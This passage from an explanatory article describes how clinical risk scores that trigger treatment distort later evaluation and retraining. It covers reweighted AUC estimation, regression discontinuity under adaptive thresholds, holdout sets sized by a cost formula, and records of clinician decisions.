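Feedback also makes it hard to compare successive models. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, a crude first model had an average error of 0.124, while logistic regression would have had an error of 0.056 if nobody had acted on the scores. After interventions based on the first model, a logistic regression trained on the new data had an error of 0.197, because the interventions had created a pattern of risk that it could not represent. An analyst comparing 0.124 with 0.197 would have kept the crude model, even though logistic regression was more accurate without the interventions.

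Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, study how to measure a model's AUC for predicting what would happen without the intervention. In their main example, a model predicts which discharged patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and staff phone those at high risk to try to prevent it. Evaluating the model on all patients mixes in the effect of the calls, and evaluating it only on patients who got no call leaves out those with high scores. If staff call everyone above a fixed risk threshold, weighting the uncalled patients cannot correct for this selection, because none of them are high-risk.

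A trial that assigns the calls at random solves this problem, because the control group is a fair sample of all patients. But using only the control group discards more than half of the data if most patients get a call. Averaging the AUCs of the two groups gives a biased estimate and can favour the wrong model. Other things being equal, the average is lower for a model that gives its highest scores to the patients the calls help most.

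Chen and colleagues instead reweight the treated patients in two ways to resemble patients who received no call. The first uses the control group to estimate each patient's risk without a call. A treated patient with an estimated risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a readmitted patient and 0.7 of a patient who stayed home. The second starts from each patient's actual outcome and corrects for the estimated effect of the call. If a call lowers a patient's risk by 10 percentage points, a treated patient who stayed home counts as 0.1 of a readmission, and one who was readmitted counts as 1.1. The method averages the AUCs from the two approaches, then combines this average with the AUC from the control group.

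One study applied a reweighting method to a trial of 1,518 patients at a Michigan medical centre, to test whether a newer risk model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than the older LACE index. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the study needed more than 1,000 trial patients when using only the control group, nearly 500 with the biased average, and 200 with the reweighting method.

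A second experiment is better evidence of the method's accuracy, because a method can detect differences easily and still detect the wrong ones. The experiment used 15,806 urinary tract infections for which laboratory tests had measured resistance to two antibiotics. The researchers treated one antibiotic as the intervention and the other as the control, so they knew both potential outcomes for every case. With samples of up to 1,000 cases, reweighting ranked 31 prediction models more accurately than the control group alone did, while the biased average ranked them less accurately. The method still requires a randomised trial and good estimates of each patient's risk or treatment effect.

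### Measuring the effect of acting on a score

An accurate score may trigger a treatment that doesn't help. If treatment starts at a threshold, a hospital can estimate the treatment's effect without a trial by comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should be similar in other respects. This *regression discontinuity* design usually assumes that the model and threshold stay fixed. If the hospital updates them from its own records, one patient's outcome can influence whether a later patient gets treatment.

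Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, extend the design to cover such updates. They calculate the score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold used in the study. Patients with similar sets of scores are comparable even if they arrived under different versions and so received different treatment. Updates can even help by creating these differences in treatment between similar patients. For example, a patient with a 12% risk gets treatment while the threshold is 10%, but a similar patient who arrives after it rises to 15% does not.

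The researchers tested the method in simulated heart-disease prevention programmes with 3,000 patients each. One run of each programme gave these estimates for patients at the final threshold:

| What the hospital updated | Outcome | Estimated effect (95% interval) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, to refer 30% of patients | Attending a prevention visit | 24.0 points (19.3 to 28.8) | 24.7 points |
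| Threshold, for a new drug | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.0 (−3.1 to −1.0) | −1.7 |
| Threshold, to reach a target benefit | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −3.0 (−3.9 to −2.0) | −2.7 |
| Model, recalibrated every 100 patients | Cardiovascular events | 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5) | 9.0 points |
| Model, with race and gender removed | Cardiovascular events | 12.8 points (3.4 to 22.1) | 9.0 points |

Every interval contained the true effect, but when the model itself changed, the estimates were more than 40% too high and the intervals were wide. Across 2,000 repetitions, the method had less bias and a lower mean squared error than four alternatives, including inverse probability weighting. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise hospitals to delay the first update and keep updates small and infrequent, since frequent updates can follow random noise.

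The design estimates the effect only near the threshold, so it can't show whether patients with much higher scores benefit. It also fails if doctors adjust a patient's entries to push the score over the threshold. The method has not yet been tested on real patients, whereas Chen and colleagues tested theirs on data from a real trial.

### Keeping the next training set usable

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score from a small, randomly chosen *holdout set* of patients. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, and the next model trains only on their data. In the retraining example, a holdout set of 1,000 patients would give an estimate close to 20%, with a 95% interval of about 17.5% to 22.5%. Patients who were scored but not treated can't replace the holdout set, because the score helped decide who went untreated.

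Doctors may still treat some patients whose scores are withheld, in which case the holdout set gives the risk under usual care. Using this set removes the model's influence on its own training data, but correcting for the doctors' habits would still require the methods described earlier.

The right size for the holdout set depends on two costs. Let $N$ be the total number of patients, $n$ the number in the holdout set, $k_1$ the average cost per patient without a score, and $k_2(n)$ the average cost per patient with a score trained on $n$ cases. The total cost is

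$$k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N-n).$$

A larger holdout set leaves more patients without a score but makes the next score more accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size for a score that identifies women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. One method gave a holdout set of 10,271 of the 400,000 pregnancies expected over five years, or 2.6%, and another gave 13,313. The expected numbers of pre-eclampsia cases were 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters. The researchers advise choosing too large a set over too small a one, because cases can rise steeply if the next model has too little training data. They did not have the original records, so they based these figures on published rates and synthetic data.

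Patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives give inaccurate scores to everyone. They accept that a hospital can't use a holdout set if going without a score is unacceptable for even one patient, and that a holdout set is easier to justify for less serious conditions such as tooth decay. Doctors who see scores for some patients may also learn to guess the scores of the others. To prevent this, a hospital can randomise by doctor, so that each sees scores for all of their patients or for none.

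Modelling the intervention avoids withholding anything. If the hospital knows that treatment lowered the risk by half the score, it can add the 10 points back to the observed 10% and recover 20%. But if it believes that treatment lowers the risk by only a quarter of the score, repeated retraining settles at 16%. The hospital may not be able to detect this mistake from the records alone, because an observed risk of 10% could mean that treatment worked, or that the untreated risk had fallen to 10% and treatment did nothing. Liley and colleagues note that measuring patients again after the intervention would help to distinguish these explanations. A hospital could also make the policy known by prescribing exactly what doctors must do at each score, but this would take away their discretion and could subject the model to stricter regulation.

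The third option is to record whether the doctor saw the score, what the doctor did and why. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and identifying decisions that doctors made without a prediction or against one. Such records would supply some of the reasons for treatment that causal methods need. But a doctor who treats a patient despite a poor prediction may have acted on a hopeful sign that nobody recorded. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also doubt that anyone can say how far a score influenced a complex decision, even when the decision is recorded. And recording reasons cannot make up for missing overlap if doctors treat everyone above a threshold.

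If a hospital can withhold the score from a few per cent of patients, doing so is the most dependable of the three options because it requires no knowledge of how doctors use the score. The hospital could then use recorded reasons and a model of the intervention to learn from the remaining patients' data, and check the resulting estimates against the holdout set.
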